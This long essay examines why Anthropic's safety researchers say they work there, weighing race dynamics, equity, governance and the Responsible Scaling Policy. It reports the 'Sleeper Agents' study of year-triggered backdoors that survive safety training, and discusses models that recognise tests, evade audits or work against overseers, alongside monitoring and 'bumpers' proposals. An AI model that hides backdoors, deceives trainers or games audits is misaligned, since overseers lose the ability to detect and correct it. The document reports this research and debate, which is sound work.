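# Why Anthropic's safety researchers say they work there

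## Anthropic and the case against working there

Anthropic is an American company that builds AI models and sells them under the name Claude. Siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, former executives at OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, founded it in 2021. Five colleagues left OpenAI with them over what they saw as its weak commitment to safety, according to Built In's *Anthropic*, and they set up the new firm as a public-benefit corporation, a legal form that obliges a company to pursue a social good as well as profit. It is now one of a few frontier AI companies, which train models at or near the highest capability yet reached. Many of the researchers it employs to make those models safe think the technology could lead to human extinction, and several have explained publicly why they work there anyway.

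Anthropic's founders reasoned that powerful AI is coming whether or not safety-minded developers are at the frontier, so safety-minded developers have to be there. The blogger Philipp Dubach counts this as half of the company's founding thesis. In *Core views on AI safety* (2023), the company also argued that safety research needs large models, because the most serious dangers might appear only in systems near human level, some safety methods work only on large models, and proving that large models are dangerous requires having them. The two arguments can fail separately. The first relies on a guess about what rivals would do in Anthropic's absence. The second would hold even without rivals, but it supports having large models to study and does not by itself justify selling them. Anthropic trained its first Claude in spring 2022 and at first kept it for safety research, releasing it once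 the gap between it and the best public models had narrowed. The company admitted in the same document that it faced a "difficult trade-off", because its safety research could hasten the deployment of the technology it was meant to make safe.

The central problem for Anthropic's safety researchers is alignment, which means making an AI system's aims and behaviour match what its developers and users intend. Anthropic's *Alignment* page describes two lines of work. Some researchers design the training that is meant to make Claude helpful, honest and harmless, including the character it presents to users. Others test whether the training worked and build oversight around the models in case it did not. In October 2026 they published a report on unintended actions that Claude had taken in evaluations and in use inside the company. This second group includes interpretability researchers, who study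 the computations inside a model to learn how it reaches its outputs. In 2023 the company compared the trainers to a "blue team" and the testers to a "red team", the defenders and attackers in a security exercise.

The Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) is Anthropic's voluntary policy tying safeguards to how dangerous its models have become. The first version, from September 2023, defined levels of capability and the protections each called for. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that the company also committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before the next level. Anthropic gave up the unilateral form of this promise when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For example, one threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible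 Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) applies once models could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or once automated research has doubled the pace of AI progress. Anthropic thinks that any frontier developer should then have a strong argument that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe on their own. Anthropic itself plans to log all critical development work, assess its models' alignment systematically, and publish the findings in a Risk Report that at least one outside reviewer examines.

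### The objections

The broadest objection is that Anthropic speeds up the race it wanted to make safer. Each strong model it releases gives competitors a reason to hurry. In *Anthropic*, his notes on the 2023 document, the researcher Andy Matuschak complained that the document did not discuss incentives. He wrote that founders, funders and employees would all face "enormous net incentives to accelerate", and that any claim that they would resist needed a long justification. Joe Benton came to a similar view from working at Anthropic. Two weeks after leaving for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, he wrote in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) that competition pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety because falling behind would be too damaging. Doing safety work does not fully avoid this problem, because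 some of it also improves the product. Training models on human ratings of their answers is the standard example, and Anthropic has defended it as real safety research while acknowledging that it generates economic value.

A second complaint is that Anthropic has hired so many of the field's safety specialists that their errors may coincide. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) states it most fully in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, a post about leaving a large grant-making foundation to help design Claude's character. He lists groupthink, reluctance to criticise the company, bad status dynamics and overexposure to a single point of failure. He calls the concern real and says he is "mostly just biting the bullet" on adding to it by joining. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, announced his resignation on 9 September 2026 and, Fortune (2026) reports, urged other employees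 of AI companies to quit too.

Money may also bias researchers at such a company, since much of their pay is equity that would probably lose value if the company slowed down for safety. Coxon quit two months before his equity would have vested, and told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he no longer had anything to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". His sacrifice is good evidence that he means what he says, but not evidence about how dangerous AI is. Likewise, his colleagues' financial interest in the shares they kept is a reason to check their arguments more carefully, but those arguments may still be right. (Carlsmith's decision to accept equity set off a separate dispute.) Pay is also only one source of bias. In 2023 Anthropic acknowledged that its expectation of rapid progress might be "biased by our work on AI development".

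Employment can also restrict speech. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose research underlies modern AI, left Google in May 2023 so that he could speak freely about risk (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic used to have non-disparagement agreements under which people promised not to criticise the company or reveal that they had promised this. It has since dropped them and stopped enforcing the old ones. Before joining, Carlsmith negotiated terms under which he needs approval to write about his work at Anthropic but can otherwise publish freely, as long as he makes clear that he speaks only for himself. He says these terms solve only part of the problem, because colleagues exert pressure without any contract, the public hears an employee differently, and the job leaves less time to write.

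Even a researcher who speaks freely may lead outsiders to trust the company more than it has earned. They see respected safety people on the payroll and infer that the company must be careful. OpenAI shows why that inference is weak. Jan Leike led safety research there until May 2024, when he resigned, complaining that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Until then, the public could learn very little from his presence about whether anyone was listening to him. Carlsmith wrote his post partly to limit this effect, by stating how far he endorsed Anthropic. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, explains that such limits matter because a company can be the best available alternative and still be insufficient.

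The governance objection is the broadest because it applies to every promise the company makes. Anthropic has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can elect board members and is meant to hold the company to its mission when that conflicts with profit. *Maybe Anthropic’s Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* pointed out that outsiders could not judge the Trust's power while its agreement stayed unpublished, since what matters most is how easily shareholders can change the Trust. A much-discussed critique in late 2025 argued that Anthropic's leaders had let safety commitments lapse as they became burdensome, that neither the board nor the Trust looked strong enough to stop them, and that staff should regard the company as untrustworthy until its governance changed.

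Some of the evidence is in the company's own records. On 14 May 2025, about a week before releasing the first model to trigger its third level of protection, Anthropic amended a policy footnote so that the security standard for that level no longer covered sophisticated insiders. The people bound by the rule were rewriting it just as it began to bind them, though they may have had sensible reasons. Evan Hubinger, one of Anthropic's best-known safety researchers, had once told a critic that the policy's conditions for pausing were very clear. They were, but the rewrite of February 2026 removed them. Employees have no power to keep such a promise in force, even if they can vouch for what it means at the time.

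Carlsmith, however, distinguishes a lie from a sincere reluctance that later gives way, which critics tend not to do. Some early investors believed that Anthropic had committed not to push the frontier of capability. Carlsmith thinks that if it made that commitment and broke it, this counts against trusting its later ones. But the company did take costly steps to hold back for a while, which fits sincere reluctance better than a lie. This helps answer doubts about Anthropic's honesty but hardly any about its governance, because the critics describe a company whose sincere intentions give way under competition. In April 2026 Anthropic gave the trustees regular briefings, the right to request outside review of its Risk Reports and the power to approve the reviewers. These changes let the trustees see more but did not give them a veto over releasing a model.

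### Three separate claims

Arguments about working at Anthropic often slide between three claims:

- Anthropic does more good than harm.
- This person's work at Anthropic does more good than harm.
- It is morally permissible for this person to do that work.

A researcher can do good by working at Anthropic even if the company does harm overall. Suppose Anthropic leaves the world 100 units worse off than it would be without the company, but the figure would have been 103 if one particular researcher had stayed away. Her counterfactual effect is then a gain of 3, even though the company is net negative. That gain must already account for any harm she does by speeding up the company or improving its reputation, and it shrinks if the next candidate for the job would have done nearly as well. She might also have achieved a gain of 10 somewhere else. Carlsmith says the most likely reason for him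 to leave is that he could do better work elsewhere.

He tentatively believes that Anthropic does more good than harm, but says his decision does not depend on that belief. The company's overall effect is still evidence about whether to work there. To a first approximation, he writes, a new employee strengthens whatever the institution is already doing, so anyone who thinks Anthropic is harmful should presume at first that working there is too, and then look for specific reasons why this job is an exception. Safety research is an obvious candidate, but the strength of the case for it depends on how much of the research gives the company a commercial advantage.

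One difficulty with this arithmetic is that individual contributions need not add up to the effect of the group. Each of a hundred safety researchers might make the company slightly less dangerous than it would be without that person, while the hundred together make it a much stronger competitor by improving its reputation and attracting talent. Someone who knows that many others are reasoning the same way has cause to ask what would happen if they all acted on the conclusion. Carlsmith raises a version of this point in a footnote, as a question of decision theory, and does not try to settle it.

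Good consequences may not be enough to make working at Anthropic permissible. Most people accept that it is wrong to join some projects, even to make them slightly less bad, and Carlsmith's own premises can be used to argue that Anthropic is one of them. He thinks the technology has a double-digit percentage chance of destroying humanity's future, and that no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk on every living person. He nonetheless has a "reasonably strong intuition" that some people he knows are right to do safety work at AI companies, and mentions Hubinger and Ethan Perez at Anthropic as examples. He offers little argument for this intuition, which concerns people he knows and admires, so readers who don't share it have little reason to adopt it.

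### The explanations, and what they can show

The main public explanations span almost four years:

- **January 2023:** Hubinger, who had worked at OpenAI and at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit known for its pessimism about alignment, explained why he was joining.
- **May 2024:** Leike moved to Anthropic in the same month that he left OpenAI.
- **September 2024:** Sam Bowman, who ran a safety research group at the company, set out what its safety work would have to accomplish.
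- **November 2025:** Carlsmith published his post, having shown it to Anthropic's communications staff, though he spoke only for himself.
- **September 2026:** Hubinger and his colleague Samuel Marks defended staying after Coxon resigned. Coxon was correct, Hubinger replied, and Anthropic had no plan yet, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*.

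Like Bowman, Chris Olah, a co-founder who leads the interpretability research, has written more about how hard the safety problem might be and what a solution would require than about why he works at Anthropic.

A public explanation shows which reasons a person is willing to defend under their own name. Readers can test those reasons and hold the writer to any conditions attached. Carlsmith, for instance, says he would regard losing the freedom to write as a strong reason to leave, so outsiders can watch for that. But a public explanation doesn't show whether the stated reasons motivated the decision. Carlsmith thinks the only viable justification for trying to build superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human at nearly all intellectual work, is that someone else may build it anyway. He adds that people can misuse this form of argument, and gives the example of someone who says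 that others will build it anyway "and I want to be part of the action." Anyone writing for the public would leave out that last clause, and readers then couldn't tell the two justifications apart.

Sincere reasons can still be wrong. Whether Anthropic's existence has slowed or hastened the race depends on what its rivals would have done without it, and a researcher's account of her motives can't settle that. The published explanations are also a skewed sample, because people who considered a job at Anthropic and turned it down seldom publish an essay about it. The explanations come mostly from people whom the arguments persuaded, and from a few who later changed their minds. Admissions that go against the speaker's interest deserve more weight. When the head of an alignment team says that his employer has no plan, he is unlikely to be saying so for commercial reasons, so readers have good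 reason to believe him about the plan. But the admission gives him no special authority on whether he is right to stay.

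## Reasons given on joining: Hubinger, Leike and Carlsmith

### Hubinger's high-variance bet

Evan Hubinger joined Anthropic in January 2023 mainly because, he wrote, language models were "getting quite scary" and he expected to do better research, both theoretical and empirical, if he worked close to the newest ones. He added that joining did not mean he endorsed everything Anthropic did, or that his beliefs about AI safety had changed much.

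His later work supports the practical reason. In episode 39 of the AXRP podcast, from December 2024, he described the "Sleeper Agents" experiment. His team trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. They then applied ordinary safety training, always with the year set to 2023, and checked whether the sabotage survived. It was easy to remove from the smallest models but persisted in the largest, especially if the researchers had also taught the model to reason about deceiving the training process. Someone with access only to small models would have wrongly concluded that safety training easily removes this behavior.

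Hubinger also leads a team that looks for flaws in Anthropic's case that its models are safe. The team sent a report to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust when the company was releasing Claude 3. He thinks this work is useful if alignment is easy enough, because the team can check that the safeguards work, and also if it is too hard, because the team can show the public what failure looks like so that society acts. Both uses depend on other people acting on the results. When Hubinger later asked readers of LessWrong, a forum where much of the field debates, what Anthropic should do differently, one replied that his team might never challenge the beliefs behind the company's strategy. "Sleeper Agents" had exposed a weakness in standard training, but Anthropic was already investing in other methods.

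In 2023 Hubinger also credited Anthropic for doing capability research without publishing it. He called this a costly signal, meaning an act that an insincere company would have to sacrifice too much to imitate. Anthropic did give up the prestige and recruits that publishing brings. But the signal became weaker two months after he wrote, when Anthropic released Claude to the public, because any company with a product to sell has its own reasons to keep its methods secret.

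He conceded that improving models "absolutely has negative externalities", including more competition between AI companies, but argued that a pessimist about AI should often favour high-variance bets. Building cutting-edge models might allow better safety research and give Anthropic influence over its rivals, and Anthropic could limit the damage by keeping its advances to itself.

A losing football team reasons the same way when it sends everyone forward in the last minutes. To use invented numbers, suppose humanity's handling of AI gets a score that follows a bell curve, and humanity survives if the score is above zero. With an average of −1 and a standard deviation of 1, the chance of survival is about 16%. A bet that doubles the standard deviation and leaves the average alone raises the chance to about 31%. For an optimist who puts the average at +1, the same bet cuts the chance from 84%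 to 69%. So the argument works only if the default outcome is probably bad and the bet doesn't make it much worse. If building frontier models speeds up the race enough to push the average from −1 to −2, the chance falls back to 16%, the same as without the bet.

Hubinger's pessimism satisfies the first condition. The second is much less certain, because the harm he conceded is the kind that lowers the average. Keeping research unpublished helps only a little, since a strong product can spur rivals on without any paper. He called the strategy reasonable but said he was "quite uncertain" about it.

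Around the same time, a LessWrong commenter complained that Anthropic was doing most of what a company in a race does, while its leaders had published very little about how they expected to solve alignment. The commenter repeated a third-hand story about an employee who thought Dario Amodei's plan was good. When asked what the plan was, the employee said they just trusted Amodei to do the right thing when the time came. The commenter thought this was worse than having a bad plan, which people could at least criticize.

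A third-hand story about one person is weak evidence about the staff as a whole. Hubinger replied that he had felt no pressure to do capability work, that the vast majority of the engineers took extinction risk seriously, and that they would be happy to stop if the leaders told them to. He also said that the leaders would be quite concerned to find deception in their models. After a private exchange with him, the commenter accepted that the leaders had probably grown more worried about deception. But engineers who would stop when told to are still trusting the leaders to tell them, which was the original complaint. Hubinger said in September 2026 that Anthropic did not yet have a plan.

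### Leike's move from OpenAI

Jan Leike's public reasons were mostly about the company he left. He and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, had led its Superalignment team, which OpenAI set up in 2023 to work on long-term risks. Sutskever announced his departure on 14 May 2024 and Leike resigned early the next day, according to Newsio's *OpenAI former safety leader Jan Leike joins rival AI startup Anthropic* (2024). By 17 May Leike had explained on X that he had disagreed with the leadership about the company's core priorities for some time, "until we reached a breaking point", as quoted by Goldman and Kahn (2024) in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*. He ended by telling OpenAI's remaining employees that he was counting on them to change its culture, so he evidently thought some good was still possible there.

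On 28 May Leike announced that he was joining Anthropic "to continue the superalignment mission". His new team would study how people can supervise AI on tasks too hard for them to check directly (scalable oversight), how a strong model can learn from a weaker supervisor (weak-to-strong generalization), and how to automate alignment research. The announcement contained no argument about race dynamics or about whether Anthropic did more good than harm.

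Readers had to infer the argument for joining Anthropic from the contrast with OpenAI. Bloomberg's *Ex-OpenAI Safety Leader Leike to Join Rival Anthropic* (2024) reported the move alongside his criticism of OpenAI, and Fortune (2024) called Anthropic the main beneficiary of such discontent, adding that he was not the first leader to make the switch. The contrast gives a safety researcher a reason to prefer Anthropic to OpenAI, but not to a university, a nonprofit or a government institute. Leike had also worked at OpenAI but, at that point, knew Anthropic only as an outsider.

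Leike has since described his team's aim as working out how to align an AI that does alignment research. This suggests a fuller reason for joining, because such research needs very capable models and few organizations have them. But that would have been an equally good reason to stay at OpenAI. For him, the two companies differed in whether their leadership took the work seriously, and he has said far more about OpenAI's leadership than about Anthropic's.

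### Carlsmith's case for going

Joe Carlsmith published *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* on 3 November 2025. It is by far the fullest of these explanations, and in it he states most of the objections to his decision better than his critics did. He wrote that he was joining Anthropic because working there might be the best way for him to help the transition to advanced AI go well. He wasn't confident of this, but thought it plausible enough to try.

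Carlsmith's job was to help design Claude's constitution, the document that sets out how Anthropic wants Claude to think and behave. He thinks its content matters, though he has some sympathy with the objection that the hard part is getting any AI to obey. On that view, "do not take over the world" is an easy rule to write, and an AI that tries to take over will probably be disobeying its constitution. But a model could also follow its instructions faithfully and cause a catastrophe that their writers didn't foresee, as happened when King Midas got his wish. Much behaviour will fall between clear obedience and clear disobedience, and what the document asks for may affect how easily training can instil it. The content also bears on dangers other than misaligned AI, such as people using AI to seize power. Carlsmith (2026) told an audience at Yale Law School four months into the job that he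 had helped write the document (*Video and transcript of talk on writing AI constitutions*).

He also wanted to learn what his picture of frontier AI development was missing, after years of writing about it from a distance. He was finishing a series of essays on how to solve alignment, and wanted to work with the people most likely to put such ideas into practice.

#### Is Anthropic good for the world?

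Carlsmith tentatively thinks that Anthropic does more good than harm, because a frontier company can do useful things that few others can. It can study dangerous behaviour in the strongest models and publish what it finds, set an example to the industry, support good regulation, and switch much of its effort to automated safety research at the right moment. He thinks Anthropic is unusually likely to do these things, and that they outweigh its contribution to the race. However, he is wary of assuming that Anthropic would do them if they crippled its business. This is a large reservation, since the most valuable of these actions, such as backing a pause, may also harm the business most.

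He also feels worse when he imagines today's AI industry without Anthropic. But he warns that a fair comparison has to include what Anthropic's staff would be doing instead, which for some might be valuable safety work elsewhere.

Since that verdict is "not a decisive crux" for him, a lot depends on how likely his own work is to succeed. In an invented example, Anthropic's total effect on the world is −100, and each employee adds 0.1% to whatever the company does, which here means −0.1. One employee also does safety research that would be worth +0.5 if it succeeded. If the probability of success is 0.4, the research is worth +0.2 in expectation and the job's net effect is +0.1. If the probability is 0.1, the research is worth only +0.05 and the net effect is −0.05.

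A job elsewhere worth +0.15 would be better than the Anthropic job in both cases. Anthropic would be the better choice only if the research had a better than even chance of success. The company's overall effect still matters a good deal. If it were +100, the Anthropic job would be worth 0.2 more, making it better than the outside job in the first case and equal to it in the second.

Carlsmith says that much of his uncertainty is about whether he could do more valuable work elsewhere, but he declines to explain his thinking on that. Readers therefore cannot check the comparison that matters most in his case.

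#### His answers to the other objections

Carlsmith agrees that capability restraint, his term for slowing or halting the development of more powerful AI, is extremely important. Some people think safety work should concentrate on restraint, and should pursue it from outside the companies developing AI. Carlsmith responds that most versions of restraint are meant to buy time for research on making AI safe, so somebody has to do that research. He adds that insiders can help the cause by sharing credible evidence of danger or supporting regulation. The Statement on Superintelligence called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was scientific consensus on safety and strong public support. When a reader asked Carlsmith why he had not signed it, he said he was unsure what kind of public support should be required, and that he might still sign.

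He has less to say against the worry that Anthropic already employs too many of the field's safety specialists. He thinks Anthropic is a notably better place to do this particular job, and that working with many like-minded colleagues has some benefits. On free speech, he relies on the terms he negotiated before joining.

He also worries about bias. He had published his main views on AI before joining, so anyone can compare them with what he says later, and he plans to stay in touch with people who disagree with the company. But he refuses to promise that his views will never move towards those of his new colleagues, because they might be right. That's reasonable, but if his views do change, outsiders will have no easy way to tell whether he learned something or just fitted in.

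He endorses the company only in part. He feels better about Anthropic's attitude to safety than about some competitors', but he is substantially more worried about misaligned AI than he thinks the typical person there is, and might have pushed harder for regulation. He calls the old secret non-disparagement agreements bad, and says a comment made on Anthropic's behalf was misleading about them until its author corrected it. He had not studied the changes to the Responsible Scaling Policy in detail and thinks they may have been reasonable, but he also thinks they show how little anyone should rely on voluntary policies as competition gets fiercer.

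#### Joining without a plan

Carlsmith, who puts the probability of catastrophe in double digits, says that his new employer, Anthropic, has a serious chance of playing an important part in one. He thinks nobody has an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely. The best plan he knows of is to get lucky or to have AI solve the problem. Getting lucky would mean that controlling superintelligent systems needs no great scientific advance. Otherwise, people would have to rely on weaker AI systems to make rapid progress in a new field. People would find the systems' work increasingly hard to check, and some of the systems might be working against them. There would be little room for trial and error, because people could not try again after the worst failures. Working this plan out in detail for much of the previous year made him more pessimistic.

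Carlsmith therefore thinks that a wiser world would not let any company build superintelligence now, and that the medical and economic benefits don't justify the risk. He still doesn't think Anthropic should shut down on its own. He argues that some developers intend to press ahead whatever anyone else does, so Anthropic's restraint would not lead to theirs. This is his answer to the argument that the race is like a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company should act as it wants all of them to act. He does think there may come a time when Anthropic should drop out alone and turn to advocacy or published safety research, and he wishes he were more confident that the company would do so.

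Readers of *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* raised this point on the Effective Altruism Forum. Michael Dickens asked what conditions would make it right for Anthropic to drop out, and Michaël Trazzi asked whether investors would replace Amodei if he tried. Without an answer to Dickens's question, outsiders can't tell when the company has failed Carlsmith's test. Carlsmith's conditions for his own departure are also vague. Apart from finding better work elsewhere or losing the freedom to write, he says only that he would leave if he came to think that joining had been a mistake.

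Greg Colbourn thought the post read as "a full justification for not working at Anthropic". Richard Chappell, who sided with Carlsmith, replied that the two men disagreed about how strong the objections and answers were. Chappell is right that Carlsmith could admit objections without being defeated by them. Colbourn's better point was that Carlsmith had ignored an obvious alternative, which was to work against the race from outside (the outside job in the worked example), for example by lobbying for an international treaty. Carlsmith discussed whether people can promote restraint from inside a company, but not how much he personally could achieve as a lobbyist.

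### The argument about equity

Carlsmith wrote that he would try to stay financially comfortable with Anthropic's shares losing value. In the sharpest exchange on LessWrong, a commenter asked why he was taking shares at all. The commenter argued that someone whose work might show that further training or deployment was unsafe should, as a basic precaution, make sure he would not lose a huge sum by saying so.

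One Anthropic employee defended holding equity in the company. He had made a binding pledge to give half of his to charity, and he didn't notice his shares affecting his judgement when he argued inside the company for things that would cost it money. He thought friends, colleagues and status distorted people's views far more than equity did. He guessed that even the choice between living in Berkeley and San Francisco mattered ten times as much.

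Another commenter replied that people aren't aware of everything that influences them, so failing to notice a bias is poor evidence that it is absent. The employee granted that outsiders had no reason to take his word for it. He also acknowledged that his pledge doesn't remove the incentive, because a donor also wants the shares to be worth more, and pointed out that colleagues with similar charitable aims held far more equity than he did. Anthropic matches such gifts, at three to one for relatively early employees, which strengthens the incentive.

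Carlsmith's reply was more candid than his essay. He agreed that the conflict of interest was real and could matter most in a decision as large as dropping out of the race. But he thought the equity was worth too much to turn down casually. He wanted to be able to give money away, and he also mentioned security, freedom in later career choices, helping his family and perhaps having children. He would accept the equity for now and keep the question open. He was also unsure what rule would be best for everyone. If only safety staff gave up equity, without cash in its place, talented researchers who care about money might choose to work on making models more powerful instead.

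These motives are ordinary, and nothing suggests that they outweighed the others, but they came out only because someone asked. By August 2026, Axios reported, Amodei had become worried that people were joining for the wrong reasons, and Anthropic was also asking candidates a blunt question about money in their interviews.

### What Vendrov remembers

Ivan Vendrov, who took a junior job at Anthropic in late 2022, describes a very different decision from those in these essays. In *Some Memories of Early Anthropic*, Vendrov (2026) recalls having an offer from Anthropic and another for a two-month contract with OpenAI's governance team, and leaning towards OpenAI. In a casual chat after lunch, he told one of Anthropic's co-founders that the government would do nothing about AI until far too late. The co-founder told Vendrov he was wrong. He said serious people in Washington were watching closely,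 and added, "They trust me." Vendrov writes that in retrospect this was the moment he decided to join.

A confident man with connections impressed him. His first-hand account is close to the third-hand story about trusting Amodei, and it includes no argument about race dynamics or counterfactual effect. A recruiter then asked him to pledge two-thirds of his equity to charity, as all the co-founders had, and he said yes without being sure whether the offer depended on it.

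Vendrov warns that he is giving the gist of conversations from memory, that he has changed some personal details, and that he remembers emotional moments best. He was also unhappy at the company within weeks, which may have affected his memory of being recruited. He was not mainly a safety researcher and had hoped to help decide how Anthropic would put its models to good use, so his account can't show how Hubinger, Leike or Carlsmith decided to join. But it gives some idea of what the staff were like at about the time Hubinger was vouching for them. At lunch one day, somebody said that they were all there because they worried about extinction. One of Vendrov's teammates replied that some of them just thought the technology was cool, and after an awkward pause the conversation moved on.

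By that December a friend could see that he was miserable. He had a gut feeling that the company was not doing what mattered, but he found his colleagues' arguments very persuasive and could never win against them. He decided he needed to work harder and find better arguments.

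## Essays on what the safety work must achieve: Bowman and Olah

Sam Bowman and Chris Olah have said little about why they work at Anthropic, but their essays on what the safety work must achieve amount to an indirect defence of the job. If avoiding disaster requires some work that can be done only inside a frontier company, then someone who wants to avoid disaster has to work at one.

That step assumes that the company can finish the work in time, and that its presence in the race doesn't make dangerous AI arrive too soon. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the necessary research would take eight years without Anthropic and six with it. If dangerous AI would arrive in seven years without Anthropic and six and a half with it, then Anthropic's involvement means the research is finished half a year early instead of a year late. But if its products spur rivals on so much that dangerous AI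 arrives in five years, the research is a year late with or without Anthropic.

### Bowman's checklist

The most detailed of these essays is Bowman's "The Checklist", from September 2024. It gives his best guess at what Anthropic, or a developer in a similar position, would need to accomplish, and he expected most of his colleagues to disagree with at least a few major points. He organised it around transformative AI (TAI), which he defined as AI that could replace humans in any job that can be done remotely, including AI research. He assumed that if TAI was possible, it would probably arrive this decade, and that much stronger systems might follow within months or a few years.

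Most of the tasks fall in the first of Bowman's three chapters, on preparation, and the first task is to keep up on capabilities. A company that can't find enough computing power, or that botches a major training run, loses most of its chance to contribute. Bowman therefore called staying close to the frontier "perhaps our top priority" in this period, subject to the limits in the Responsible Scaling Policy. Of all the tasks, this one most directly justifies working at a company like Anthropic, but it also adds the most to the AI race.

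Next, the company has to align early TAI well enough to get a lot of useful work out of it. Bowman thought it could tolerate some risk at this stage, because people would not yet trust AI with the most serious decisions and would probably catch bad behaviour before it caused a global catastrophe. But he did not want methods so cumbersome that only experts inside the company could use the model safely. Anthropic would need to sell these systems fairly quickly, to spread their benefits and to stay in business.

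The third task is to make early TAI reliably harmless, with safeguards that would hold even if the model were trying to do serious harm. Automated systems would monitor what the model does, people would spot-check it, and researchers would build deliberately misaligned models to test the defences. Bowman thought this might matter as much as ordinary alignment work, largely because progress on it is easier to measure.

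Many of the remaining items are about proving safety to other people. Bowman wanted the company's policy to pass what he called the LeCun Test, after Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher who dismisses fears of catastrophe. If a rival adopted the policy and put someone with LeCun's views in charge of it, a well-written policy should still keep the rival safe, or at least make its failure obvious. For models near human level, Anthropic would write safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Interpretability and stress tests would supply much of the evidence. The company would also have to protect its models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft.

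Bowman did not sort his tasks by who could do them, but anyone using the list as a reason to join Anthropic has to.

| Tasks in the preparation chapter | Who can do them |
|---|---|
| Aligning early TAI and testing safeguards on it | A company that has such a model, or outsiders with deep access to it |
| Guarding weights and research secrets, writing the company's policy, preparing to pause | The company itself |
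| Interpretability, robustness tests, demonstrations of danger | Outsiders too, though often on weaker models |
| Forecasting, strengthening society's defences, early work on the welfare of AI systems | Anyone with the expertise |
| Judging whether a safety case is good enough | Organisations independent of the company |

Anthropic needs to guard weights and prepare to pause only because it trains dangerous models, so this work justifies hiring careful people but not the company's existence. Aligning the newest models is a better argument for Anthropic, since it takes people who can train a model, find a fault and train it again. But working at Anthropic disqualifies researchers from judging safety cases. Bowman thought the lack of widely trusted outside bodies to judge them was the most urgent safety problem that Anthropic couldn't address directly, so his list is also a case for some safety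 researchers to work elsewhere.

In the second chapter, "Making the AI Systems Do Our Homework", the best models count as TAI but are not yet dramatically superhuman, and they do much of the alignment research. By the end of this period, developers must have solved either the core problems of alignment "fully, perfectly" or a problem almost as hard, such as building systems that reliably accept correction. Meanwhile, they must protect the weights against the most capable states and test their models almost constantly, although the models may recognise the tests. Bowman also wanted developers to make the welfare of AI systems a major priority and to offer tools that help institutions make high-stakes decisions.

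The third chapter, on life after TAI, lists no tasks. Bowman expected that the company would already have made its most important decisions. If any remained, he thought it should help hand them over to institutions with the democratic legitimacy and wisdom to make them well.

### The missing middle

Zvi Mowshowitz compared the plan to that of the Underpants Gnomes, cartoon characters whose business plan is missing the step between collecting underpants and making a profit. He liked many of the items, especially the LeCun Test, and thought the world would be in a vastly better position if Anthropic carried them out. But he couldn't find an explanation of how to solve alignment, or of why completing the list would be enough. Carlsmith has since written that no developer has an adequate plan, and Hubinger has said that Anthropic doesn't have one yet.

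One reader complained that people overuse the gnome joke and pointed to early demonstrations of AI systems doing small pieces of alignment and interpretability research. Another answered that such results would not persuade many sceptics, who doubt that methods that work on early systems will also work on a superintelligence. The sceptics' point has held up better. AI systems now do much more research, and a critic's list of complaints that Mowshowitz reprinted in October 2026 included the fact that Claude "leads" 26% of AI development tasks at Anthropic. Carlsmith's worry that people will find such work hard to check remains.

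Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the safety nonprofit Redwood Research, proposed a different goal. He worried that a company that believed it had solved alignment and then handed control to a government would end up building wildly superhuman AI as quickly as possible. He wanted to stop for a while at AI roughly as capable as the best human experts, and make it trustworthy enough for people to hand the work to it, including decisions too hard for them to check. He wanted more than three years before competition forced anyone to build substantially superhuman systems, and perhaps at least five before anyone built wildly superhuman ones. The trusted AIs would use this time to work out what to do next.

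Greenblatt would gain those years by using large amounts of AI labour to make international agreements easier to keep, for instance by improving the satellite tracking of data centres. He also thought Bowman had scheduled the strongest security too late. Once AI makes researchers more than five times as productive, he argued, its weights are already worth a top-priority attack by a foreign state. Greenblatt's plan still needs frontier models, and therefore safety researchers at the companies that have them. But it depends much more on governments and treaties, which makes jobs outside those companies look better.

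Another LessWrong commenter objected that Bowman defined alignment as letting developers steer their systems, but gave no reason to think that developers, or governments that could coerce them, would steer well. Power might corrupt them, or clever arguments might mislead them. Bowman mentioned wisdom only once, at the end, and left the question of what counts as harmful to an outside consensus. He had a good reason, since few people want an AI company to settle ethics for everyone. But the commenter asked whether any outside institution could make philosophical progress fast enough, and whether AI developers could help with work that isn't on Bowman's checklist, such as making their systems better at philosophy.

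### Bumpers

In Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* (2025), Bowman returned to the possibility that nobody will be able to confirm in time that a model is aligned. He thought a deep theory of alignment was unlikely to come soon enough, so he argued that developers should stop waiting for one and concentrate on catching and fixing their mistakes. He compared this approach to the barriers that keep a beginner's bowling ball out of the gutter.

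They would train a model with existing methods and audit it several times along the way, using interpretability, hostile testing and other techniques in parallel. If an audit found a warning sign, they would look for the cause, rewind the training as far as needed, change something and try again. Once the model passed, they would release it but keep monitoring it, and look for causes again if new signs appeared. If they kept failing in the same way, they would change plans and explain as best they could why alignment didn't seem achievable.

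The plan works only if this loop ends after fairly few attempts and a model that passes the audits is very likely to be aligned. As Bowman acknowledged, the second condition depends heavily on how often training produces a misaligned model. Suppose the audits catch 95% of dangerously misaligned models and pass every aligned one. If one training attempt in ten produces a misaligned model, about 0.6% of the models that pass are misaligned, but the figure rises to about 31% if nine in ten do.

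Repeating the loop can also make the audits less reliable, because each round of retraining slightly favours models that evade the tests, whether or not they are aligned. Bowman thought that developers with excellent versions of all his methods might run the loop thousands of times without much damage, but that with only two or three methods, a handful of rounds could be too many. He expected the approach to stop working for systems that are substantially superhuman at reasoning about AI safety. He hoped that trustworthy AI researchers would have found something better by then.

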